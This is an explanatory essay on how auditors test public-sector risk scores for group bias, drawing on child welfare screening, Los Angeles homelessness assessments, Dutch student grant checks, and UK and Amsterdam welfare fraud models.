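Without random assignment, an auditor can still calculate the lowest and highest values that the missing outcomes allow. In Michigan, 12.5% of calls about Black children led to no placement and then to another investigation, and another 2.6% led to foster care. The auditor needs the share of calls that would have led to another investigation if every child had stayed home. For Black children, that share is 12.5% if none of the children in foster care would have faced another investigation, and 15.1% if all of them would have. For white children, the range is 13.7% to 15.4%. Every combination of values in these ranges gives a gap in screeners' decisions of 4.95 to 5.1 points, so the missing outcomes barely change the estimate.

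The range is as wide as the share of people whose outcomes are missing. New York judges detained about 30% of Black defendants, so the same calculation would leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points in their potential for misconduct. Bounds are therefore most useful when the agency intervenes with few people. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) applied bounds to national data, which lacked random assignment, and again found that Black children enter foster care more often than white children with the same potential.

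Allegheny County did not appear to assign calls at random, so the range of 8.8 to 10.5 points also comes from bounds. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) explained in an earlier draft that they took ten possible values for each race's potential for maltreatment and calculated the gap for all 100 combinations. The range is not a confidence interval, and it leaves out some sources of error. If staff investigated a family and no child entered foster care within six months, the calculation treats the children as having had no potential for maltreatment. Some may have been safe because the investigation led to help. Since staff investigated Black families more often, this could understate Black children's potential and make the gap look too large.

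The Michigan researchers tested for a similar problem. They calculated bounds on the gap in investigators' decisions while allowing contact with an investigator to raise or lower a child's risk. If contact could change the risk by up to 1 point in either direction, the gap was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. A gap of zero was possible only if they allowed effects of about 5 points in opposite directions, with contact making Black children safer and white children less safe. This is more useful than a general warning that the assumptions may fail, because readers can judge whether such effects are believable.

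### The objection that removal is a product of the system

Random assignment and bounds help with outcomes that are missing or that the service changed, but not with an outcome that is the wrong measure of need. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks makes this objection to the AFST in *Automating Inequality* (2018). She argues that the tool predicts how officials will treat a family rather than harm to a child. It also relies on records of public services, which poor families use far more than families who can pay for private treatment or child care.

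The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that analyzes evidence of rights abuses, examined the tool in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2023). They argued that its developers had presented policy choices as technical ones. One example is the rule of showing only a household's highest score, which gives a family with more children more chances of a high score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that referrals involving Black children tend to include more children.

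The Michigan results strengthen the objection to using removals. Among investigated children who would have faced another investigation, investigators placed 13.4% of the Black children and 7.6% of the white children in foster care. If Allegheny County's investigators behaved the same way, even a model that predicted removal perfectly would give Black children higher scores than white children in equal danger.

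Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that removal decisions may be biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed that bias because investigators do not see the score. They conclude that a change in error rates after 2016 is still informative. This is a good defense of their before-and-after comparison, but it does not show that the score is right for both groups, or that the gap at equal potential was really 8.8 to 10.5 points.

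Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, a separate team from the one that studied housing, raised another criticism in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They compared the decisions staff made using the AFST with those the tool would have made alone. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9 points with staff in charge and would have been 20 points with the tool alone. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limits.

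Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to run without people. The two findings are compatible, since one study compares staff using the tool with the tool alone, and the other compares them with staff before the tool was introduced. Staff using the tool may produce a smaller gap than either staff or the tool would alone. But Rittenhouse and colleagues' objection does not settle whether the score is biased, which still matters because a high score makes investigation the default. A 20-point gap does not prove bias either, because it does not control for other differences between the groups.

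Some evidence suggests that screeners can spot an incorrect score. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score shown was wrong.

### What staff do with a score

Comparing people with the same score tests how staff apply the score only if they use it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 referrals. The county had a similar tool, also scored from 1 to 20, and randomly chose which teams could see the score. Those teams were told to look at the score after their first discussion and then make a final decision.

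Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and paid attention to very high or low ones. They mostly ignored scores in the middle, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, often by noting that the tool relied on a family's history and could not take the current report into account. High scores changed only two decisions, and the researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Still, an auditor who found equal investigation rates at each score in such an office would have learned little about the score's influence. Allegheny County's default at high scores may explain why its tool had a clearer effect.

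Experiments can measure that influence directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports an experiment that randomized whether supervisors saw a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided them with more services, with little change for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though part of the drop may have occurred because children in foster care were no longer at home. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

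Sometimes a similar comparison arises by accident. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) are studying a large US county whose computer system could show the score in morning screening sessions but not afternoon ones. Their data cover about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Such a study needs to account for differences between morning and afternoon cases that are unrelated to the score.

An earlier field experiment by Grimon and Mills, *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2022), also randomized workers' access to a score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access reduced the number of children who went to the hospital with injuries and reduced racial disparities in contact with child protection, especially among low-risk children. Only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black, so the result on race is based on few cases. Hospital visits for injuries are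 a better measure than removal because they do not depend on how a screener or investigator judged the family, although they miss neglect that never leads to a hospital visit.

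## Checking the steps before and after scoring

Scoring is one of several steps toward getting a service. Before scoring, a homeless person has to reach the agency and complete an assessment. Afterward, they have to meet a program's rules, get a referral, find a landlord who accepts them and keep the home. Two groups can fare differently at any of these steps, and equal rates at one step are no evidence of equal rates at the others.

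### Following people from first contact to a lasting home

An auditor can write a group's overall success rate as a product, in which each rate covers only the people who completed the step before:

P(still housed) = P(assessed) × P(eligible | assessed) × P(matched | eligible) × P(moved in | matched) × P(still housed | moved in)

Here is an invented example that starts with 1,000 homeless people in each group. The percentages give the share of the previous row.

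| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 800 (80%) | 700 (70%) |
| Eligible, with documents ready | 600 (75%) | 420 (60%) |
| Matched to a home | 240 (40%) | 168 (40%) |
| Moved in | 216 (90%) | 126 (75%) |
| Still housed after two years | 162 (75%) | 84 (67%) |

The agency matches eligible people in both groups at the same rate, but people in group A are almost twice as likely to end up with a lasting home. Multiplying the ratios between the groups' rates at each step gives 1.14 × 1.25 × 1.00 × 1.20 × 1.125 = 1.93. Eligibility contributes the largest ratio, 1.25. An auditor who compared only how the agency matches eligible people would find no difference between the groups.

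The people who reach a late step are not a random sample of those who started. If missing documents stop more people in B, those who get through may be unusually well organized or have a very determined caseworker. They might then deserve a higher move-in rate than A's members, in which case equal rates would hide a problem with landlords. The auditor therefore has to measure need at each step, not only at the start.

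The route people took also matters. In Allegheny County, the gap after the switch arose mostly among clients who took the substitute survey. Other people may reach housing without any score, and an audit of scored clients would miss them.

### The score gap in Los Angeles

Los Angeles used the same questionnaire as Allegheny County for single adults, with scores from 0 to 17. It used a related one for people under 25. When a home became vacant, staff called matchers looked for someone who met the building's rules. Two matchers told reporters that they started with people who had scores of 17, 16 and 15.

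*How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* describes how reporters at The Markup, a news organization, investigated the scores in 2023. They used a public records request to obtain 158,509 assessments from the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), a joint city and county agency. They dropped the family assessments, which lacked details about household members. That left 139,931 assessments of adults and young people from January 2016 to October 2022. The reporters compared how often each group scored high enough for the top priority level.

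| Share with a top-priority score | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2016–2022 | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Adults, 2021 | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Young adults, 2021 | 67% | 56% | 46% |

The gap between Black and white people persisted from year to year. Among adults, it shrank only slightly when the reporters adjusted for the year, sex, veteran status, part of the county and whether the person was 60 or older. Black adults scored points less often on every part of the questionnaire, so no single question explained the gap. The largest difference among adults was in substance use, where 35% of white adults and 24% of Black adults got a point. Among young people, the largest difference was in mental health, where 45% of those who were white and 30% of those who were Black got a point.

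Lower scores are not proof of bias, because White homeless people might really have had more health and drug problems, as in case 2, where one group is needier. But Black clients might also have been less willing to disclose such problems. The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* describes Chantel Jones, a Black woman whose first score was too low for housing. Years later she took the survey again with a case manager she trusted, said more about her drinking and mental health, and scored higher. About a year after that, she moved into a studio apartment.

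Case managers were instructed not to tell clients about the scoring, but people who knew of it could ask for a new assessment. Some case managers reportedly gave everyone on their caseload a 17. An auditor should therefore compare how often each group gets reassessed and who conducts its interviews. The Markup could not make these comparisons because the file held only each person's latest assessment and did not identify the interviewer.

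A test of bias needs a yardstick, which researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) and the University of California, Los Angeles, built from county records. USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) reports on their three-year project, known as CESTTRR. They linked 71,747 adult assessments from 2015 to 2018 to adverse events over the next two years:

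- an emergency or inpatient visit at a county health facility;
- a psychiatric crisis stay;
- a jail booking or probation;
- a diagnosed substance use disorder;
- death.

The questionnaire predicted these events barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. To measure bias, the researchers converted scores into probabilities, p, and averaged 1 − p among people who went on to have an event. This average, the share of their risk that the tool missed, was 60% for Black clients and 54% for white clients.

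This evidence is useful but incomplete, and a calibration test would be more direct. Because the score predicts adverse events so weakly, people who have an event score much like everyone else in their group, so the gap among them largely repeats the overall difference in scores between groups. The gap indicates bias if Black clients had adverse events at least as often as white clients. The researchers report that Black and Latino clients generally got lower scores even when they were more likely to have these events.

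### Lower scores without fewer places

Black people in Los Angeles apparently received no less housing than white people, although they would have received less if the score had decided everything. According to The Markup, a committee that LAHSA had set up to study homelessness among Black people reported in 2018 that Black people were slightly overrepresented in permanent housing programs compared with their share of the homeless population, and Latino people were slightly underrepresented.

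The USC project found a similar pattern in supportive housing, which combines a subsidized home with services. Black people received 51% of these places between 2016 and October 2018. They accounted for 47.5% of the assessments the researchers set aside for testing, which come from roughly the same years. Carroll (2023) writes in *New report combines social work and artificial intelligence to address racial bias*, a USC article about the project, that Black people did not receive housing at the same rate as white people, but the project's own figures do not support that.

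The size of the advantage depends on the comparison group. According to Our Weekly's *Rehousing system ends homelessness for thousands in first half of 2021* (2021), Black people received about 45% of 10,373 permanent placements in those six months but were 34% of the homeless population. This apparently large advantage is based on comparing a single-night homeless count with placements that go to people who pass through the system over months or years. The people who asked for help in a given period are a better base for a service rate.

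A score gap need not become a service gap, partly because far more people qualified than could be housed. More than 60% of adults scored above the threshold for supportive housing, but only about 12% received it within two years. Staff had to choose among qualified people by other means, such as a building's rules, a client's preferences or a case manager's appeal. About 14% of the people who got supportive housing had no score.

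The score still mattered. Fewer than 9% of adults who scored 11 were listed as matched but not yet housed, compared with more than 33% of those who scored 17. Black clients scored lower but did not get housing less often, so on average they must have got it more often than white clients with the same score, unless people without scores account for the difference. As in case 1, staff may have been making up for low scores rather than showing favoritism. The USC researchers had no data on the other factors in these decisions, so they could not say which ones affected the outcome.

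LAHSA told The Markup that the tool had the potential to favor some racial groups, but this was "not actually reflected in housing placements". That is a reasonable defense of the overall results, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire is unbiased, because a low score could still hurt a Black client who had no case manager to argue for an exception. Equal rates can also hide unequal service if one group is needier, as in case 3.

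The Markup could not confirm LAHSA's statement from the file. The category "Permanently Housed" included people who had found a home on their own as well as people the system had matched. The file also gave only each person's current status, so someone who had moved into supportive housing and later returned to the street could appear as homeless, with no record of the placement. If Black residents lose their housing more often, the file undercounts the homes they received.

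Counts of people in the category "Matched to Permanent Housing, Not Yet Housed" can also mislead, because people leave it when they move in. Suppose an agency matches 100 people from each of two groups every year, and people in one group wait three months to move in while people in the other wait six. On any given day, the category will include about 25 people from the first group and 50 from the second, so the group that waits longer will look better served. To avoid this, an agency should record the date of every step and how each person found housing, and an auditor should follow everyone assessed in a given period for the same length of time.

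### Who stays housed

The 2018 report also found that Black people returned to homelessness more often than any other racial or ethnic group. California Policy Lab's *Report Finds and Explores Anti-Black Racial Inequities in Who Returns to Homelessness* (2021) covers single adults in supportive housing between 2010 and 2019. About a quarter of Black residents left and became homeless again, and they were 39% more likely to do so than white residents.

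The difference fell to 19% after the researchers adjusted for residents' demographics, their earlier homelessness and use of services, the type of housing and the specific program. The adjusted figure is useful for finding causes, but it would be a mistake to treat the part of the gap removed by the adjustment as harmless. If the system sends Black clients to worse programs, adjusting for the program introduces included-variable bias.

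In interviews and focus groups, some Black residents described unsafe buildings and complaints that nobody dealt with. They also said that case managers changed too often to give steady support. Program staff mentioned racially discriminatory lease enforcement. These accounts cannot show how much each problem contributes, but they suggest changes an agency could make without altering the score.

### Fairness in allocation and in outcomes

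*Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang, Dullerud, Aghaei, Rice and Vayanos, 2022) sets out a framework for this kind of audit, with Los Angeles as its example. The framework separates the program the system recommends for a person, the help the person receives, and what happens afterward. At each stage, an auditor can compare whole groups or only people who share a legitimate factor, such as a risk score.

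The framework also includes a check on the step between recommendation and receipt. Among people with the same recommendation, each group should be equally likely to receive something other than what was recommended. Caseworkers in Los Angeles had described Black clients who were recommended for housing but could not find a landlord willing to take them. Comparing recommendations alone would miss these cases.

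Jo and colleagues then ask whether a system can be fair in both allocation and outcomes. Let b be the share of a group that would avoid homelessness without help, h the share that gets housing, and τ the amount by which housing raises a person's chance of success. If places within each group do not go especially to people who benefit more or less than average, the group's success rate is b + hτ. With the same h in both groups, success rates are equal only if

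h × (τ_B − τ_A) = b_A − b_B

Suppose b is 60% in A and 40% in B, and the agency can house 20% of each group. Housing would have to help people in B by 100 percentage points more than people in A, which is impossible.

Giving people with the same risk the same chance of housing helps, but it may not be enough. The following example uses the 60% and 40% from Jo and colleagues' own example and adds some invented details. Each group has 100 people. Of those at low risk, 70% avoid homelessness without help. Of those at high risk, 20% avoid it without help and 60% avoid it with housing. Group A has 20 high-risk people and group B has 60. The agency has 40 places and gives them only to high-risk people.

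| Rule | Places for A and B | People who avoid homelessness in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| No housing | 0 and 0 | 60 and 40 |
| Same share of each group | 20 and 20 | 68 and 48 |
| Same chance at the same risk | 10 and 30 | 64 and 52 |
| Every place to B | 0 and 40 | 60 and 56 |

The first allocation gives the groups equal service rates, but it houses every high-risk person in A and only a third of those in B. The second satisfies conditional parity with a perfect risk score, but it leaves a 12-point gap in outcomes. With 80 places, the agency could house everyone at high risk, but outcomes would still differ, with 68 people in A and 64 in B avoiding homelessness. With only 40 places, giving them all to B brings outcomes closest to equal, but it leaves every high-risk person in A without a place.

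Jo and colleagues also prove that an agency can often narrow the outcome gap by considering how much each person would benefit, and narrow it further by using group membership directly. But considering benefit may mean passing over the most vulnerable people, and the law often forbids using group membership. They conclude that policymakers generally have to choose between equal allocation and equal outcomes.

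The choice may be less stark in practice, because the proofs assume that the agency cannot change how well housing works. The interviews with Black residents suggest that it can, by providing safer buildings and steadier support. If housing raised a high-risk person's chance of success to 70% instead of 60%, housing everyone at high risk would give both groups in the example a success rate of 70%.

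A gap in outcomes does not show that a risk score is biased, because the gap may come from differences in risk that existed before anyone applied for help, or from what happens in the building afterward.

The USC researchers tested a matching system like this on historical data and estimated that it would raise the share of people who avoided a return to homelessness by at least 1.9 percentage points. Adding a rule that favored minority groups in either allocation or outcomes lowered this gain by no more than 0.01 points. The estimates depend on predictions of how people would have fared in programs they never entered, so the researchers present them as a proof of concept.

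### Rewriting the questions

CESTTRR's main product was a shorter questionnaire for single adults. The team worked with an advisory board of people who had been homeless and staff who worked with homeless clients. A statistical model first kept only 9 of the 35 questions. Community members objected that this left out important topics, and the final version has 19 questions.

Choosing the questions and points for accuracy alone raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.64, but racial gaps remained, and new gaps appeared for white women and people over 60. The researchers therefore altered the training data. They relabeled some people from favored groups who had low predicted risk but had suffered an adverse event as having had none. They made the opposite change for some people from disadvantaged groups with high predicted risk, then retrained the model.

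| | Old questionnaire | Revised questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Extra risk missed for Black clients, compared with white clients | 5.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Extra risk missed for Latino clients, compared with white clients | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Adverse events in the top-scoring tenth | 49% | 57% |

Despite these improvements, the new tool is still a weak predictor. A model that also used county service records and other background data reached an AUC of 0.83. The change to the training data also needs its own check, because it brings the groups' average scores closer together among people who have an adverse event, but a given score may still mean a different risk in each group. The gains also shrink if an agency sets the priority cutoff below the 17 points the researchers recommended, a score that only about 5% of past clients would have reached.

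The most heavily weighted question gives a client 5 points for having been held by law enforcement for more than 24 hours in the past six months, while other answers add 1 to 3 points. The model originally assigned it 14 points, but the researchers reduced this because it was so much higher than the others. Jail bookings count as adverse events, so both the question and the outcome measure depend partly on policing.

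The advisory board also rewrote most of the questions. The old questionnaire asked whether drinking or drug use had led to a client "being kicked out" of housing. The new one asks whether drinking or drugs may have created barriers to housing, and tells clients they will not be punished for answering "yes." Interviewers should first build some trust, find a private place and offer the client a different interviewer.

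In a pilot with 49 clients, 98% said they were comfortable with the process. The researchers did not keep the clients' answers, so the pilot could not show whether the new wording narrowed the racial gap. The accuracy and bias figures come from applying the new points to old answers to the old questions. If people now disclose more, scores will rise, and the rise may differ by race.

A less biased score might reduce Black people's share of housing if staff followed it strictly. Black people made up 45% of past clients who would have scored 17 or more on the revised tool, compared with 51% of those who actually got supportive housing. This is a reason to track placements as well as scores, though it does not make the new score unfair.

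### What Los Angeles uses in 2026

*Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, from the Los Angeles County Department of Homeless Services and Housing, announces April 2026 sessions for staff who will use the LA HAT. This 19-item tool replaces the old questionnaire for adults and assesses their vulnerability to "possible adverse events". It matches the CESTTRR tool in length and purpose, so it is very probably the same tool or a close descendant.

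The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) had already ended the score's use as the main factor in assigning supportive housing. Under this guidance, adults needed a score of at least 8 on the old questionnaire or a recommendation from a case conference. They also had to be enrolled in a participating program and have identification and proof of a Social Security number on file. Among people who met these conditions, priority depended on how long they had been homeless or enrolled, or on a case conference.

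Under such rules, a racial gap among people who score well above 8 matters much less than before, because a 9 and a 17 both pass. A gap near the threshold still matters. So do differences in who has documents, who gets into a participating program and whose time on the street is on record. An auditor who tested only the new questionnaire would miss those differences.

The USC researchers' results predate the reform's use, so they cannot show whether it worked. The researchers recommended regular checks of who receives housing, by race and ethnicity. A useful check would compare adults assessed before and after the LA HAT was introduced, follow both groups for the same length of time, and report a separate rate for each step from assessment to two years in a home. It would also have to separate the tool's effect from the effect of the 2023 matching rules.

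## Scores that select people for fraud checks and tax audits

A fraud check can delay an honest claimant's benefit payments or lead to a home visit, so a group is harmed when its scores are too high. An agency can check everyone above the cutoff and nobody below it even if the score puts honest members of one group above the cutoff more often than honest members of another.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 claimants in each group, 100 of whom have an error in their claim.

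| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error that score above the cutoff | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct claims that score above the cutoff | 90 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| All claims the agency checks | 170 (17%) | 350 (35%) |
| Checks that find an error | 47% | 23% |

The marginal disparity, or gap in overall check rates, is 18 percentage points, but the agency checks both groups at the same rate at any given score. Among people whose claims are correct, it checks 10% of group A and 30% of group B. To calculate those two rates, an auditor must know which claims were correct, including the ones nobody checked.

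### How past checks shape the record

An agency learns about an error only if someone examines the claim. Suppose 10% of claims in both group A and group B contain an error, and the agency checks 100 random claims from A and 300 from B. It finds 10 errors in A and 30 in B. If a developer trains a model on these results and treats every unchecked claim as correct, the model will estimate that errors are three times as common in B. The agency then sends three-quarters of the next year's checks to B, where it finds three-quarters of that year's detected errors, and takes this as confirmation that the score works. More data collected this way would never correct the mistake.

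The developer could instead train the model only on checked claims. That would work here, because the agency chose claims at random within each group and would find errors in 10% of the checked claims from each. But real agencies mostly check claims that look suspicious. If staff need less reason to check someone in B, a smaller share of B's checked claims will contain errors, and B will look more honest than it is. Heavy checking can therefore raise a group's count of detected errors while lowering its error rate among checked claims.

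Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) studied a similar distortion in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. Researchers often test for bias in the use of force by comparing Black and white people in police records of stops. Those records include only people whom officers stopped, so if officers stop Black people for less serious conduct than white people, the two groups are not comparable.

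In this invented example, officers see 200 people from each group, 100 doing something serious and 100 doing something minor. They stop everyone doing something serious, but they stop people doing something minor only if they belong to group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious conduct | 100 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 20 | 24 |
| Stops for minor conduct | 0 | 100 |
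| Force used in those stops | 0 | 4 |
| Force rate in the stop records | 20% | 14% |
| Force rate among everyone officers saw | 10% | 14% |

In the records, officers appear gentler with B, although they used force against more of B's members in both categories. Adjusting for the seriousness of the conduct would reveal the 4-point gap among serious cases. It would still not capture the gap among minor cases, because the records contain no minor cases from A for comparison. Knox and colleagues reanalyzed New York stop records and found that the usual comparison severely understated racial bias in the use of force.

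An audit of benefit fraud has the same weakness if it starts with people already under investigation and compares how many receive a penalty.

### Checking a random sample

An agency can break this cycle by using some of its checks on claims drawn at random, whatever their score. The error rate in each group's sample then estimates the rate in the whole group. With 1,000 random checks per group and a true error rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. If only 2% of claims contain an error, the margin is 0.9 points, almost half the rate itself, so estimating the rate of rare fraud requires much larger samples.

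The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns for research. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used these audits to show that taxpayers with higher incomes more often understate what they owe. Ordinary audits could not have shown this, because the IRS picks returns that already look risky. Yet in the most recent years the study covers, the IRS audited the lowest earners as often as the highest.

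Random checks burden people whom nobody suspects, and they don't correct for investigators who judge one group more harshly. Hiding the reason for a check from the investigator helps, but the investigator may still know or guess the person's group.

### Dutch student grants

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a simple scoring rule to choose whose living arrangements to check. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), students scored higher if they were younger, attended vocational education or lived closer to their parents. All three factors can be related to ethnic background, although none is a direct measure of it.

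Journalists raised concerns after surveying more than 80 lawyers. In 97% of the lawyers' cases, the accused students came from migrant backgrounds, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. That figure justified an inquiry, but it could not show whether the checks were biased, because students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those DUO checked.

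The nonprofit Algorithm Audit then examined the process in two reports to the Dutch parliament. The first, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing prejudice"), appeared in March 2024. For the second, an addendum in May, Statistics Netherlands supplied aggregate figures on the migration background of more than 300,000 students from 2014 to 2022. The main finding was that the process as a whole was biased against students with a non-European migration background, as summarized in Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination*.

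Differences in how often DUO selected each group overall cannot show whether the score was biased or the groups misused the grant at different rates. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that Statistics Netherlands also cautioned that its figures could not show whether the inspections were fair. Penalties would have been a poor measure of misuse too, because DUO could sometimes withdraw a grant after a few conversations with neighbors.

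The law on indirect discrimination required DUO to justify its rule, so the legal case did not require proof that every group misused the grant equally often. DUO had given some students higher scores without proper justification and had never evaluated how well the rule worked. It had also ignored a warning. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that DUO knew in 2010 that its staff mainly chose vocational students with foreign-sounding surnames for home visits.

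The education minister suspended the algorithm and apologized for indirect discrimination. In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory control process was invalid, according to Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*. DUO switched to choosing home visits at random. These visits could also provide the missing estimate of misuse in each group, as long as inspectors require better evidence than neighbors' impressions.

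### Universal Credit advances in Britain

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, an advance before their first payment. Since 2021-22, a model has scored requests for these advances for fraud risk. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that developers trained the model on past claimant data and fraud referrals. Earlier suspicions may therefore have shaped the fraud labels it learned from. The model sends high-risk requests to staff, who decide whether to pay.

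DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) analyzes requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares each group with a comparison group on how often the model referred a request and how often staff refused a referred request. A ratio of 1 means the two groups had the same rate.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Refusal ratio among referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
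| Ages 16–24 | Ages 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Ages 55–65 | Ages 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Claimants aged 66 and over had a referral ratio of 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP's test is a poor one because it counts it as a good sign when the referral and refusal ratios move in the same direction, which can fail to happen even when a model makes no mistakes. Suppose fraud occurs in 10% of one group's requests and 20% of another's, and a model refers exactly the fraudulent requests. The referral ratio is 2 and the refusal ratio is 1, so the test would flag the model. The test can also miss a problem. The model got a good result for couples, although staff refused referred couples only a quarter as often as referred single claimants, which suggests that the model refers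 couples on weaker grounds.

The refusal ratio is a version of the outcome test, so inframarginality could explain some of these differences. The evidence of bias is fairly strong for people aged 55 to 65, whom the model referred far more often and with less success. The evidence is ambiguous for non-UK nationals, because similar refusal rates would result if fraud were more common in requests under their names or if staff were stricter with them. Either way, non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely as UK nationals to face an unnecessary check, in which a request was referred and then approved.

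DWP sensibly points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high fraud rate in one group's recorded requests does not mean that its members commit more fraud. But honest people whose details resemble the ones fraudsters invent still face more checks.

To learn whether the referral ratios are justified, DWP needs the fraud rate among all requests from each group. It may already have the data, because staff review a random sample of low-risk requests along with high-risk ones, without seeing the risk rating. DWP used the combined sample to calculate that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as random selection. It could also estimate the fraud rate in each group by breaking down the results by age and nationality and weighting high-risk and low-risk requests by how common they are, but the published assessment does not do this.

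DWP's analysis does not cover race or sex. DWP analyzes answers to optional equality questions only if at least 70% of claimants respond, and too few of the people the model referred had done so. Age was therefore the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", kept the model running and promised to retrain it. It noted that a person makes every decision and that a referral typically delays an approved payment by one day. The model's benefit also looks modest. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests.

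In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP gave assurances that nationality was not a risk factor. These assurances do not answer the concern, because other inputs can be related to nationality, and DWP's own figures show a large difference in referrals.

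In October 2026, a member of Parliament asked for AI referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gives no such rates. It says DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", a statement that does not cover models that send cases to staff for review. In November, International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that picks existing claims for review, where staff again make the decisions. DWP could review randomly chosen claims from the start to measure each group's error rate before the model affects which claims are in the record.

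### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam tried to deal with bias before fully deploying its model, Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the attempt, using the city's code and tests the city ran for the reporters. Smart Check used 15 facts about each welfare application to predict whether it was worth investigating. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

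The training data came from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgments. The next table shows how the original model performed.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Flagged, of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Not worth investigating, of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
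| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, yet flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct. This conflict arises, as with COMPAS, because the groups had different recorded rates. The figures in the table imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. Because the rates in the dataset are so high, it cannot show how common errors are among ordinary applicants. Caseworkers' past suspicions may also have produced part of the difference between the groups.

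The city chose to equalize the last row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. But this share also depends on how many people in a group have nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group in this dataset, innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for innocent Dutch applicants.

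The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones.

Developers then reweighted the training data. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among applications labeled worth investigating, and did the reverse among the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between that label and traits common among non-Western applicants. Wrong flags became almost equally common in the two nationality groups, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

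From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city also carried out more investigations than before, with little change in how often they found a problem.

Lighthouse Reports could not determine why the bias reversed. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the older data, and the investigators' judgments may have changed. The report gives no margins of error, so chance may also have contributed. The excess investigations probably occurred because more than half the training cases were labeled worth investigating, which led the model to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants. A higher cutoff could have reduced the number of flags.

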